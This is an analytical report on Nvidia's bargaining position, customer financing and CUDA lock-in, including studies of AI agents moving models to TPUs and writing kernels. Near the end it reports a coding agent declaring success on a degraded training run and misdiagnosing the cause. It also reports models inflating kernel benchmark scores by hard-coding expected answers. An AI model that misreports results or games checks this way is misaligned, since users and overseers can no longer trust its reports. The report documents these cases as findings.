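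The split between customer groups gives a rough estimate of the effective number of final owners. If five hyperscalers shared the $60.1 billion equally, each would account for 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales. The effective number would then be 16 if all the other customers were very small, or 14 if twenty equal neoclouds made all the other purchases. Real shares are less equal, which lowers the number, so Nvidia probably has the equivalent of about a dozen equal customers.

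### The price a large buyer can refuse

A dozen customers would not be a problem for Nvidia if none of them had an alternative. The bargaining power of a large customer comes from being able to spread the cost of designing a chip over many copies. Solving the break-even formula for the GPU's price instead of the volume gives the highest price that a company with this alternative should accept:

p = (c + o + F/N)/r − o

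The table uses the earlier illustrative figures: $18,000 for a custom chip (c), $20,000 for each chip's other lifetime costs (o) and $1 billion for the design (F). As before, N is the number of custom chips and r is the share of a GPU's work that each one does. The GPU's list price in that example was $40,000.

| Custom chips the buyer would need | Highest GPU price if r is 0.7 | Highest GPU price if r is 0.8 |
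|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $177,000 | $152,500 |
| 50,000 | $63,000 | $52,500 |
| 250,000 | $40,000 | $32,500 |
| 500,000 | $37,000 | $30,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $35,000 | $28,000 |

At r = 0.7, a company that needs 10,000 chips is better off buying GPUs than designing its own chip unless a GPU costs more than $177,000, so Nvidia can ignore its threats to switch. For a company that needs 500,000, designing its own chip becomes the better choice once a GPU costs more than about $37,000, so it can demand a discount of 7 per cent. Beyond that size, a better custom chip helps the buyer much more than a larger order. Raising r from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the most the large buyer would pay for a GPU by $7,000, while quadrupling its order lowers it by only about $2,000.

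The cost of the custom chip also matters. MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, an article by an investment researcher, describes a hypothetical custom chip that would cost a hyperscaler $14,000 to $15,000, including the design partner's profit. At that cost, and with r at 0.7, the buyer of 500,000 could refuse any price above about $32,000.

Once a company has paid for the design, F/N drops out of the calculation. The limit at r = 0.7 is then $34,300 at any volume, which makes the threat more credible than when the chip was only a plan. A chip programme can therefore pay for itself even if the company keeps buying mostly GPUs. Amazon, which has its own chip, Trainium, agreed in August 2026 to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. Each $1,000 off the price of a GPU would save Amazon $2 billion, twice the illustrative cost of a design. Neither company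 has published the price, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon got a discount because of Trainium.

Nvidia has more to lose when more of its sales go to customers who can credibly threaten to use their own chips. This concentration does little harm while custom chips are mediocre, but it lowers Nvidia's margin more as they improve. Suppose that a GPU costs Nvidia $12,000 to make and that it can charge different customers different prices. If 56 per cent of sales go to large buyers with chips at r = 0.7, discounts for them reduce Nvidia's average margin from 70 per cent to about 69. If their chips reach r = 0.8, the average falls to 65 per cent. If every customer had a chip that good, it would be 60 per cent.

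A hyperscaler's threat to leave also works only if Nvidia would lose sales as a result. In August Kress said that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's sales would double the next year, but that supply would limit growth to about 70 per cent. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she raised the growth forecast to 75 per cent in November. When another buyer is waiting to pay $40,000 for the same GPU, Nvidia loses nothing by refusing a hyperscaler a discount.

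Nvidia's margin was 74.8 per cent in the October quarter, slightly higher than a year before. Kress expected it to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter, but she attributed the fall to memory costs and said that price increases would follow. There is no sign here that hyperscalers are forcing prices down, though they might have been paying even more without their own chips.

Kress did say that Nvidia had given certain customers with strong credit longer to pay for big orders. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January, according to NVIDIA (2026), partly because sales had grown. The extra time is worth little compared with a discount, because at 5 per cent interest, two more months to pay saves a customer less than 1 per cent of the price.

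### Who chooses the hyperscalers' GPUs

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, objected to treating hyperscalers as the real customers. In their April interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that five hyperscalers provided 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue and had the resources to do without its software. Huang replied that most of this business served outside customers. He said that Amazon's cloud uses most of its Nvidia GPUs for them, and that Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds use all of theirs that way. He did not list Meta, which needs a great deal of computing for its own social networks.

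If Huang is right, the bargaining calculation applies to much less of the market. A hyperscaler can run its own search engine or shopping site on its own chip, but not the workloads of tenants who have asked for GPUs. MBI Deep Dives accepts this part of Huang's argument and compares the hyperscalers to distributors for Nvidia. As long as tenants prefer GPUs, a hyperscaler has to pay Nvidia's prices, because the tenants can go to a neocloud instead.

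Older estimates support the distinction. Bajarin (2025), in *Understanding Hyperscaler Custom ASIC Strategy*, estimated that Google ran the vast majority of its internal software on TPUs and kept most of its GPUs for cloud customers. Amazon's computing capacity was about half GPUs and half custom chips, and it used the custom chips mainly for itself. Bajarin doubted that hyperscalers would persuade many outside customers to use their chips, though at least one very large customer, Anthropic, later ordered both TPUs and Trainium.

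Microsoft had the most GPUs of the three clouds, which Bajarin attributed to its work for OpenAI. In Huang's terms, all of that capacity was external, but it depended heavily on one tenant, whose needs strongly influenced what Microsoft bought. Patel made a similar point in answer to Huang, saying that the real users of the computing power on Amazon's cloud are Anthropic, OpenAI and other big labs, which can make different accelerators work.

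Huang called the premise wrong and said there were tens of thousands of AI companies. But when Patel asked why Anthropic was buying so many TPUs, Huang said Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend" and accounted for all the growth of both the TPU and Trainium. The claim about growth is surely too strong, since Google also needs TPUs for its own products. But if it is roughly true, one customer's decision was enough to create a large outside market for two rivals to the GPU.

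Who chooses the chip depends on more than whether the use is internal or external. Google chooses the chips for internal uses such as its search engine. Among external customers, a start-up that rents eight GPUs usually wants whatever its software already runs on, while a lab that rents a gigawatt can negotiate over the hardware and has engineers who can adapt its models. A company that pays a cloud by the token to use a model is also an external customer, but the cloud or the lab picks the chip, and the customer may never know which chip it is.

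The effective number can measure this if each share counts the GPUs whose type one organisation decides. Suppose four clouds each buy a quarter of all GPUs, and the same two labs rent from all four. Each cloud uses a fifth of its GPUs for its own products and rents out the rest, so the accounts always show 80 per cent external use.

| GPUs rented by the two labs, in equal parts | GPUs rented by thousands of small tenants | Effective number of decision-makers |
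|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | about 100 |
| 40% | 40% | 11 |
| 60% | 20% | 5 |
| 80% | 0% | 3 |

Huang's objection holds completely if the four buyers have no large tenants, because the market they serve is then very dispersed. But if two labs rent all the chips that the clouds don't use themselves, the market is even more concentrated than the list of buyers suggests.

The hyperscalers do not publish how much they rent to each tenant, but Kress said on Nvidia's August call that labs whose purchases Nvidia supports with its own money or credit would provide roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the next year. If that quarter came equally from OpenAI and the one other lab she described, the effective number of decision-makers could not exceed 32, even if every other customer were tiny. The actual number would be lower, because other labs and the hyperscalers' own products also take large shares.

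Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. She said one 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At that density, 12 gigawatts would hold more than four million. OpenAI rents much of its computing, but its volume is well beyond the last row of the bargaining table.

Huang's own account also points to a few large tenants. In Nvidia's July results he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that several labs were now growing alongside start-ups and open models. Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion* reports a more critical view from Morgan Stanley, which called Nvidia's business "balance sheet-as-a-service" because so much revenue came from a few big customers, some of them with funding from Nvidia.

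The best evidence for a broader market is the growth of smaller AI companies. Kress counted nearly 20 start-ups with annual revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 two quarters earlier. She also said that venture capital for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, with about 70 per cent of it spent on computing. She did not say how much of that money went to the frontier labs, so the total is weak evidence of how many companies are choosing chips.

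Large tenants can also design their own chips. OpenAI has already developed one, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, although Tunguz says that frontier labs and neoclouds, unlike the hyperscalers, build no competing chips. On the August call, the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. Huang answered that many such chips only do inference for one cloud or one service. He expected the labs to need computing all over the world, often in data centres that other companies had built, where Nvidia's systems would already be available.

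There is good reason to expect the labs to keep buying GPUs, but they could still move some of their work to other chips. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue at $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin. If OpenAI used its own chips for a tenth of its planned 12 gigawatts, Nvidia would lose $30 billion to $48 billion of sales over several years. The loss would appear in the accounts as lower orders from several clouds and neoclouds, even though a single company's decision had caused it.

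## Which ways of spreading AI create buyers for GPUs

AI can reach another billion people without adding any organisations that choose hardware. A new chatbot subscriber increases demand for computing, but the company that runs the model, or the cloud provider that hosts it, chooses the chips. The spread of AI weakens the largest buyers' bargaining power only if it brings in organisations that choose their own chips.

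Suppose three labs each choose the chips for 20 of the world's 100 units of AI computing, and 10,000 smaller firms choose the chips for the other 40. The effective number of decision-makers, calculated as for Nvidia's customers, is about 8. If AI use doubles and all the growth goes through the three labs, the number falls below 5. If all the growth goes through the smaller firms, it rises to 33.

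Demand can also grow without new users. Huang estimated in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that an agent, a model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. If most agents run on a few labs' services, those labs will also choose the chips those agents use.

### Subscriptions and paid interfaces

Frontier labs sell people subscriptions to their models and charge software developers by the token. In both cases, the lab and its cloud suppliers choose the chips based on cost, availability and how well a particular model runs on them. Anthropic runs its models on custom chips (TPUs and Trainium) as well as GPUs, so a new Anthropic customer may increase demand for custom chips.

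This channel is a large part of Nvidia's business, since the labs that Nvidia supports with its own money or credit should provide about a quarter of that business next year. But the channel creates very few new buyers, and those few are big enough to design their own chips.

Start-ups that build products on AI are harder to classify. The nearly 20 that Kress counted with annual revenue above $1 billion include Together AI, which runs open models for other companies and so has to choose hardware, and Figma, which makes design software. A company like Figma can add AI features by paying a lab for tokens, in which case it has no more say over the chip than a chatbot subscriber has. Kress said these start-ups develop and run their products mainly on Nvidia's hardware, but some may do so only because a lab or a cloud provider chose it.

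### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. That gives thousands of organisations a reason to choose chips. Huang told analysts that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's hardware, because it is already in clouds, company data centres, workstations and robots. He said the use of open and closed models was "skyrocketing", but did not give each one's share of the total.

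He explained that companies should rent general intelligence from a lab wherever they can, as Nvidia does for its own staff, and use open models to build systems around their private knowledge. On that view, open models add to the demand for closed ones. The effect on hardware still depends on who runs the open models. A company can run one on its own servers or on rented GPUs, or it can pay an inference provider by the token, in which case the provider chooses the chip.

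Paying a provider to run a model is often cheaper than buying GPUs to run it, because a GPU costs its owner almost as much when it is idle as when it is busy. Suppose a provider keeps its GPUs busy 60 per cent of the time and charges 50 per cent more than they cost. A company that pays the same for GPUs must keep them busy more than 40 per cent of the time to save money by running the model itself. A tool that staff use for eight hours each working day keeps a GPU busy for at most 24 per cent of the week. If the provider moves to a custom chip that cuts its costs by a quarter, and passes on the saving, the company must keep its GPUs busy more than 53 per cent of the time.

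Open models can spread widely while a fairly small number of providers choose the chips. Those providers have good reasons to use GPUs, because they have to offer many models, new ones appear every few weeks, and most come from labs that work on GPUs. But open weights do not tie a model to the chips it was trained on, and a provider with enormous demand for one popular model can afford to adapt it to cheaper hardware. In August 2026, Amazon agreed to offer Nvidia's own open models, called Nemotron, on its Bedrock service, where customers typically pay by the token.

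Agents could shift the balance back towards owned hardware. Huang said that people who run agents on Nvidia's DGX Station, a powerful workstation, keep them working day and night because there is always something to do. A machine in constant use easily passes the 40 per cent threshold. Huang was advertising a product, but owning does make sense for a company with enough continuous work to fill a machine.

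### Servers that companies own

A company that buys its own servers chooses the chip itself. Some buyers want to keep data or methods off shared machines, and some need an "air-gapped" data centre, with no connection to outside networks. Kress named the trading firms Hudson River Trading and Jane Street as customers that use Nvidia's systems to speed up quantitative trading.

These buyers are the least able to afford the fixed cost of a custom chip. They also tend to lack the staff to assemble processors, networks and software from different suppliers. Huang said they don't buy chips one at a time and "really need an entire factory platform built for them". They therefore choose mostly among products that server makers already sell and support, which favours Nvidia and, to a lesser extent, AMD. Google and Amazon would need to sell complete systems, with support, to compete for these buyers,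 and their outside sales so far have depended on very large customers.

This channel is small. The four industries for which Kress gave figures account for only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Even if their purchases tripled while its other data-centre sales stayed flat, their share would reach about 15 per cent.

### National computing projects

Governments pay for AI computing, or help others build it, so that their countries do not depend entirely on foreign clouds. Nvidia says its sales for such projects more than tripled in the year to July 2026 and grew by 35 per cent in the last quarter, though Kress did not give an amount. Most of the sales went through regional neoclouds, such as Yotta in India, Firmus in Australia and Cassava Technologies in Africa, so they overlap with Nvidia's neocloud business.

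The regional cloud usually picks the chip, and its government influences the terms. Kress argued that a country can give land and power to a local company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler". The same preference for local companies discourages use of TPUs and Trainium, which customers have mostly had to rent from Google and Amazon. Nvidia sells hardware to local owners and does not run a competing public cloud. It also supplies a reference design for the whole data centre, which helps inexperienced operators. Japan's national AI company, Noetra, is using that design for a site where it plans to create open models.

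The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* describes an agreement to install another 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia over three years. By Nvidia's own figures for power and revenue, if they were all Rubin GPUs, they would need 1 to 1.5 gigawatts and bring the company $40 billion to $60 billion. That is $13 billion to $20 billion a year, or 4 to 6 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the four quarters to October 2026. Earlier and cheaper GPUs would bring in less, and the plan may change, but a few agreements of this size would be worth more than everything that car makers, banks, manufacturers and hospitals buy for their own premises.

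National projects don't always favour GPUs. A government that wants independence from American clouds may also want it from American chips, if it has an alternative. In China, AI has spread quickly and Huawei sells accelerators for the leading open models. In the July quarter, Nvidia earned less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Hopper chips shipped to customers based in China, and Kress left Chinese data-centre sales out of the company's forecast. American export licences also limit those sales, so Chinese preferences are only part of the explanation.

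### Uses outside language models

Drug discovery, robotics, driving and engineering create demand for GPUs from organisations whose main business is not AI. Bristol Myers Squibb is investing in a Rubin system to speed up drug research, after Roche and Eli Lilly built systems. Samsung uses an Nvidia software library to calculate the patterns for printing circuits on silicon, and Kress said this made the calculation up to 20 times as fast.

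GPUs have a technical advantage here because these customers often combine a neural network with simulation, graphics or ordinary data processing. According to The National CIO Review, Huang argues that Nvidia's libraries let one set of machines do all of this work. A chip designed mainly for large matrix multiplications might run the neural network well, but the customer might still have to buy other hardware for the simulation. Each use is also too small to justify designing a chip for it, while a GPU can serve hundreds of such uses.

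Amazon has its own accelerator, Trainium, and some of the best chip engineers in the industry, yet it has agreed to use Nvidia's simulation software, physical-world models and small Jetson computers for its warehouse robots. Trainium is designed for very large models in data centres, so Amazon would have to design other chips and rewrite much of the software to use its own hardware throughout the robotics work.

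Sales are still modest, judging by the small share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from the four industries in Kress's figures. These uses help Nvidia keep customers who have no suitable custom chip, but they won't soon replace a hyperscaler's orders.

### How Nvidia tries to widen its market

Most buyers other than hyperscalers get Nvidia's hardware through neoclouds. Nvidia expects neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. It puts the equipment for Blackwell at $25 billion per gigawatt, so the additional 5 gigawatts require about $125 billion of equipment. All customers other than hyperscalers together bought $120 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the nine months to October, so neoclouds probably account for most of that group's spending over the year.

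A neocloud has no chip of its own to promote, and small tenants can rent GPUs from it if a hyperscaler steers them towards other chips. But neoclouds have to borrow heavily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 per cent in October. A company that borrows the full price of a $40,000 GPU at that rate pays $6,000 in interest in the first year, compared with $2,000 at 5 per cent. Without help, many neoclouds would struggle to compete with hyperscalers that can pay from their own cash.

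Nvidia therefore uses its financial strength to support its customers, in so many ways that The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls it "something of a central bank" for companies that expand its market. The table lists the main forms of support. The amounts come from different dates and cover different kinds of risk, so adding them together would be misleading.

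| Support | Amount | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in frontier labs | nearly $50 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs |
| Guarantee for a campus in Ohio | $105 billion | OpenAI |
| Cloud and data-centre lease commitments | $102 billion | $32 billion directly with neoclouds |
| Direct investments in AI clouds | more than $7 billion | neoclouds |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' own leases | up to $3.5 billion | neoclouds |

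Nvidia's lease commitments, which Tunguz reports, help with a shortage of buildings and power. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia as saying that it has signed data-centre leases of about 15 years and expects to reassign them to other companies. Nvidia can therefore secure a site before finding a company to fill it with GPUs. The guarantees of neoclouds' leases cover land, power and buildings if a neocloud fails to pay.

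In July 2026 Nvidia added a financing arrangement for neoclouds that want many small customers. Lenders prefer one large tenant with a long contract, which pushes a neocloud towards renting its whole site to a hyperscaler or a frontier lab. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum amount of the capacity and takes a share of the rental income above that level. The neocloud can then borrow without a dominant tenant. This is the most direct of Nvidia's financing methods for increasing the number of organisations that choose GPUs.

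To illustrate Nvidia's risk, suppose a neocloud wants to buy $4 billion of Nvidia's equipment, on which Nvidia would make a gross profit of $3 billion. Nvidia guarantees the neocloud $600 million of income a year for five years, in return for a tenth of any income above that.

| Yearly rent from customers | Effect of the guarantee on Nvidia over five years | Nvidia's profit including the sale |
|---|---|---|
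| $1.5 billion | gains $450 million | $3.45 billion |
| $300 million | loses $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| None | loses $3 billion | none |

At a 75 per cent margin, Nvidia can pay out half of the guarantee and still profit from a sale it would not otherwise have made. When GPUs are scarce, however, another customer would have bought the same equipment without a guarantee. Nvidia then gains only a possible share of the rent and a more varied customer base, and it bears the whole loss if the neocloud can't find tenants.

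The largest guarantees do little to spread the choice of hardware among more buyers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) puts the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus at $105 billion, 30 times Nvidia's maximum exposure on neoclouds' own leases. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment there. According to Jon Peddie Research, the leases run for 20 years and allow limited exceptions. Nvidia has thus used its credit to keep OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeño, largely out of a site that could hold 1.5 million GPUs. This protects Nvidia's sales but leaves the market as concentrated as before.

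### Open models and the Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia also gives away models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 500 models and 250 datasets that Nvidia has published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Nvidia makes its money from hardware, so it benefits when good software for that hardware is free. Its engineers can also choose model dimensions and number formats that suit its next GPU, as Google does with Gemini and the TPU.

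In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, test, adapt or run them. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other makers' chips and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to use it.

The promise rules out the crudest way to exploit the purchase, but Nvidia can still decide which hardware Hugging Face's engineers test first, which examples they write and which option appears first on a page. These choices could influence companies with no strong preference about chips, which often include small buyers, but would hardly affect a lab with its own kernel writers.

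The price looks small compared with the business it might protect. It equals about ten days of Nvidia's revenue at the rate of the October quarter, or roughly $65,000 for each of 200,000 companies. If Nvidia makes a gross profit of $28,000 on a $40,000 GPU, the purchase pays for itself once those companies have bought, or led a cloud provider to buy, about 460,000 more GPUs than they otherwise would have, an average of 2.3 each. Many of the companies will never run a model of their own, so a minority of heavy users, or the providers that serve them, would have to buy most of these GPUs.

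### Stricter terms for neoclouds

By November 2026 Nvidia was asking more of the companies it supports. Tunguz quotes Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, as saying that the company would be "disciplined & selective". Neoclouds would have to bring their own capital and buildings already connected to power. Kress also said that the guarantee for OpenAI's campus takes effect only when financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

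The change had begun before Huang left. *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huang and Kress started to doubt the return on some deals about a month after announcing the financing programme in July. Nvidia reduced its commitment to the Ohio lease and had paused some other deals by the end of August. In October Huang told the heads of neoclouds to make their customers pay in advance, and said Nvidia could give the capacity to Elon Musk instead.

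Huang sounded much more enthusiastic in public. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reported the same month that he called neocloud demand "off the charts", and that Nvidia was in talks to support Firmus after the Australian company failed to float its shares. Both attitudes make sense if many tenants want GPUs but some neoclouds charge too little or cannot raise enough money. By then investors were worried as well, and shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 per cent in a week.

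Tunguz argues that stricter financing returns bargaining power to the hyperscalers, because a varied set of buyers is Nvidia's best defence against custom chips. This is plausible for the smallest neoclouds, which have no other guarantor. Following Huang's advice on advance payment could also have the unintended effect of leaving neoclouds with fewer and larger tenants, because a frontier lab or a hyperscaler can pay for a year of computing in advance but a start-up with little cash can't.

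### Is demand independent if the seller finances it?

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia invests in a lab or guarantees a neocloud's income, the recipient buys Nvidia's GPUs, and the purchase then looks like evidence of strong demand. Tunguz (2026) calculated in August that Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. Nvidia also took part in 129 venture deals in a year, compared with 49 in 2023, and Dina reports that those deals made up 27 per cent of global venture investment by value. Other investors supplied much of that money, so Nvidia's own share was smaller.

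The objection matters to the claim that diffusion protects GPUs, even if every customer pays its bills. A buyer that chooses a GPU because it comes with Nvidia's guarantee might have chosen another chip on equal terms. The same doubt applies to custom accelerators, since Huang attributed Anthropic's choice of TPUs and Trainium to investments by Google and Amazon. If all chip suppliers subsidise their customers, orders partly reflect how much each supplier is willing to spend.

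Kress herself raised the charge of "circular financing" on Nvidia's August call and rejected it. She said Nvidia does not lend to neoclouds, and independent lenders assess every project on its merits. She said the labs have more customers than they can serve but are too young to borrow on the terms such large projects need. If one of them buys less than planned, she argued, someone else can use the GPUs. She also said most of the computing Nvidia ships goes to customers with strong credit ratings or to companies backed by one.

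This is a reasonable answer to whether Nvidia will lose its money, at least while GPUs are scarce. It would be much weaker in a downturn, when many neoclouds could be looking for tenants at once. The reply has other problems as evidence of independent demand. Lenders who rely on Nvidia's guarantee have less reason to examine the neocloud's own prospects. And a neocloud backed by a highly rated company may be renting its site to a hyperscaler, which makes the loan safer without adding a new buyer.

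Nvidia's financing cannot account for most of its sales. The company forecasts revenue growth of 75 per cent for its next financial year, and a quarter of its business comes from labs it supports financially. If that quarter disappeared and nobody else bought those GPUs, revenue would still grow by about 31 per cent. Some of the remaining sales also depend on guarantees to neoclouds, so the independent part is smaller than this calculation implies.

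Dina's account in the *Journal* of what Huang told his finance team is more troubling for Nvidia. According to Dina, Huang said that large cloud companies planned to use other chips, and that this left Nvidia with more silicon wafers and memory on order than it needed. If so, Nvidia had a reason to finance other buyers even as it told investors that it could not meet demand. Its sales to hyperscalers later grew strongly in the October quarter, which does not suggest that many GPUs were going unsold. But Nvidia orders wafers and memory years ahead, so a decision by hyperscalers to use other chips could take several quarters to reduce its sales.

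## Software lock-in when AI can write the software

Nvidia's financing is one reason to choose GPUs. Another is that most AI software already runs on them, and moving it to another chip takes skilled engineers a long time. AI models can now do part of that work.

### Where CUDA sits

An engineer usually writes a model in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for neural networks. PyTorch is the most widely used, and Google develops another, JAX. The framework turns the model into a sequence of operations, and a compiler may merge neighbouring ones so that the chip accesses memory less often. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular chip. A communication library moves data between chips, and a driver loads the kernels and starts them.

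| Layer | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, XLA | XLA | Neuron compiler |
| Language for kernels | CUDA C++, Triton | Pallas | NKI |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | part of XLA | Neuron's own library |

On a GPU, CUDA supplies nearly everything below the framework, including libraries of finished kernels. A model written in PyTorch may contain no CUDA code, but it relies on kernels that other people wrote with CUDA. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 540 operations in PyTorch's full library. The maker of a new chip has to supply most of them before ordinary models will run.

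Huang gave Dwarkesh Patel two other reasons to build on CUDA. So many people have used it that when a program fails, developers can usually assume the fault is in their own code. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are also in use, so software written for one can run almost anywhere.

### Moving a model to another chip

To move a PyTorch model from GPUs to TPUs, a company has to:

1. replace instructions that name Nvidia's hardware, and update libraries that don't recognise the new chip;
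2. find or write kernels for operations that the new chip's software lacks;
3. limit how often the sizes of the model's inputs change, because the compiler may prepare a new program for each size;
4. divide the work among several chips without changing the calculation;
5. compare the results with a run on GPUs, and then speed up the slow parts.

The steps for Trainium are much the same, but anyone who writes kernels has to learn NKI, Amazon's kernel language. An NKI programmer handles data in tiles with one side fixed at 128 and explicitly moves them between three kinds of memory (Tang, Huan and colleagues, *NKI-Agent*, 2026).

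In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) tested how much of this work AI can do. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move ten PyTorch research projects from a small Nvidia GPU, the L4, to a single TPU v5e. Eight moves succeeded, meaning the TPU version either supported the original paper's main claim or matched what the code did on the GPU. The median project took under two hours of the agent's time and about $10 of tokens. People had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project.

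Of the agent's 70 runs, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. The most common cause was the third step, in which repeated compilation made some programs tens of times slower while they appeared to work normally. Only three projects ended up both faster and cheaper on the TPU.

The most worrying failure came in a separate test with four TPUs. Training finished without an error and the agent reported success, but accuracy was 84.9 per cent instead of 86.5, lower than that of the older method the project was meant to improve on. Training software often limits the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, so that one odd batch of data can't do much damage. The limit should have applied to the average of the four chips' adjustments, but an old library applied it to each chip's adjustment before averaging. If the adjustments are 4, 0, 0 and 0 and the limit is 1, the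 average is 1, which is within the limit. Applying the limit to each chip first cuts the 4 to 1, and the average falls to 0.25. When Sun and colleagues asked why accuracy was low, the agent wrongly blamed the TPU's number format, although a single TPU with the same format had matched the GPU.

Checks for such errors are hard to automate. In the main experiment, early comparisons between the TPU and the GPU stopped seven runs, and six of those stops were false alarms. A company with good tests would be safer, but only seven of the 148 projects that Sun and colleagues collected had any tests written by their developers.

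### A fixed cost for each buyer

The cost of moving a model to a different chip hardly depends on how many chips will run it. Suppose a company spends $1.6 million a year on engineers who move its models and keep them working, and $400,000 on checking the results. If the new chip cuts the computing bill by 20 per cent, moving saves money only if that bill exceeds $10 million a year. At the $11 an hour per GPU that Google was paying xAI, $10 million rents about 100 GPUs for a year.

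A company with an eight-GPU server would save about $150,000 by switching to custom chips, but would spend $2 million moving its software. Its software may well be simple enough to move for less, but the price would have to fall by more than nine-tenths for the switch to pay off. A lab that rents a gigawatt of GPUs for $12.5 billion a year would save $2.5 billion. Even if moving its software cost a hundred times as much as the small company's, the $200 million bill would be only 8 per cent of the saving.

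### Routes around CUDA

Several tools lower this cost by making code less specific to one chip. Triton is a Python-like language for kernels in which the programmer describes operations on blocks of data and leaves many hardware details to a compiler. It began on GPUs, and Nvidia's engineers contribute to it. Zhu and colleagues brought it to MTIA-2i, Meta's own inference chip. They had to write a compiler from scratch because the chip works very differently from a GPU. Meta now uses Triton kernels on the chip in about 60 types of model, where they account for half the layers. A language like Triton therefore moves much of the work from each kernel's author to the chip's maker, who does it once for everybody.

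JAX programs go through XLA, a compiler that can produce code for TPUs, GPUs and other chips. When XLA's code is too slow, engineers can write a TPU kernel in Pallas, an extension of JAX. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) describes Pallas's compiler as an "escape hatch" from XLA. But most companies' models are in PyTorch, and Google engineer Lee Howes told The Stack that accessing TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult". Google's first attempt to run PyTorch on TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyTorch/XLA required intrusive changes to a model's code, compiled slowly and lagged behind new PyTorch features.

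Google and Meta released its successor, TorchTPU, as open-source software on 20 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports that at about the same time Amazon opened a public test of TorchNeuron, its equivalent for Trainium. With TorchTPU, a programmer can often move a model by changing the word "cuda" to "tpu". Basile and colleagues at Google tried it on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They concede that changing this word alone will not give the TPU's full speed, because the model's dimensions and operations may suit a GPU better.

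Sun and colleagues compared the two packages by training a small language model, GPT-2, on the same TPU.

| Hardware and software | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 GPU | 3.68 hours | $3.14 |
| TPU v5e with PyTorch/XLA | 2.44 hours | $2.93 |
| TPU v5e with TorchTPU | 1.98 hours | $2.37 |

TorchTPU needed no changes to the project's original files, and accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the GPU's. The comparison covered only one small model on old, cheap chips, but better software made the same TPU more attractive.

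Running finished models is also getting easier. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can run PyTorch models on TPUs without changes to their code. In April, Huang complained that TPUs would not appear on SemiAnalysis's inference benchmark. By September, SemiAnalysis's *AI inference glossary* (2026) described preview results for Google's Ironwood TPU, which ran Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 through TorchTPU and vLLM.

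### Can AI write the kernels?

Writing kernels is a good task for AI because a computer can check whether the output is right and measure how long the kernel takes to run. In the best-known test, KernelBench, a model has to write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists specialised systems that pass 81 to 100 per cent of KernelBench's middle-level tasks on Nvidia's A100 and H100.

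The reported speed-ups are less reliable. One system, KernelBlaster, reports an average speed-up of 10.2 times, but its geometric mean, which a few extreme results affect less, is only 2.6. Models can also inflate their scores by writing the expected answers into the code. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) applied stricter checks to seven leading models on Nvidia's H200 and let PyTorch use a faster number format in the comparison. No model then beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. GPT-5.5's score fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88. Nvidia's libraries are hard to improve on, but a company that wants to leave CUDA only needs kernels for the other chip that are correct and reasonably fast.

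Models have seen much less code for those chips. Tang and colleagues at Amazon gave Claude Opus 4.8 150 tasks on first-generation Trainium hardware. It solved 6 per cent in a single attempt, and 77 per cent when it could compile its code, test it on the chip and try again up to ten times. A typical mistake was to call a matrix-multiplication function that doesn't exist in NKI, which immediately causes a compiler error. Tang and colleagues did not measure speed, so some of the correct kernels may be too slow to use.

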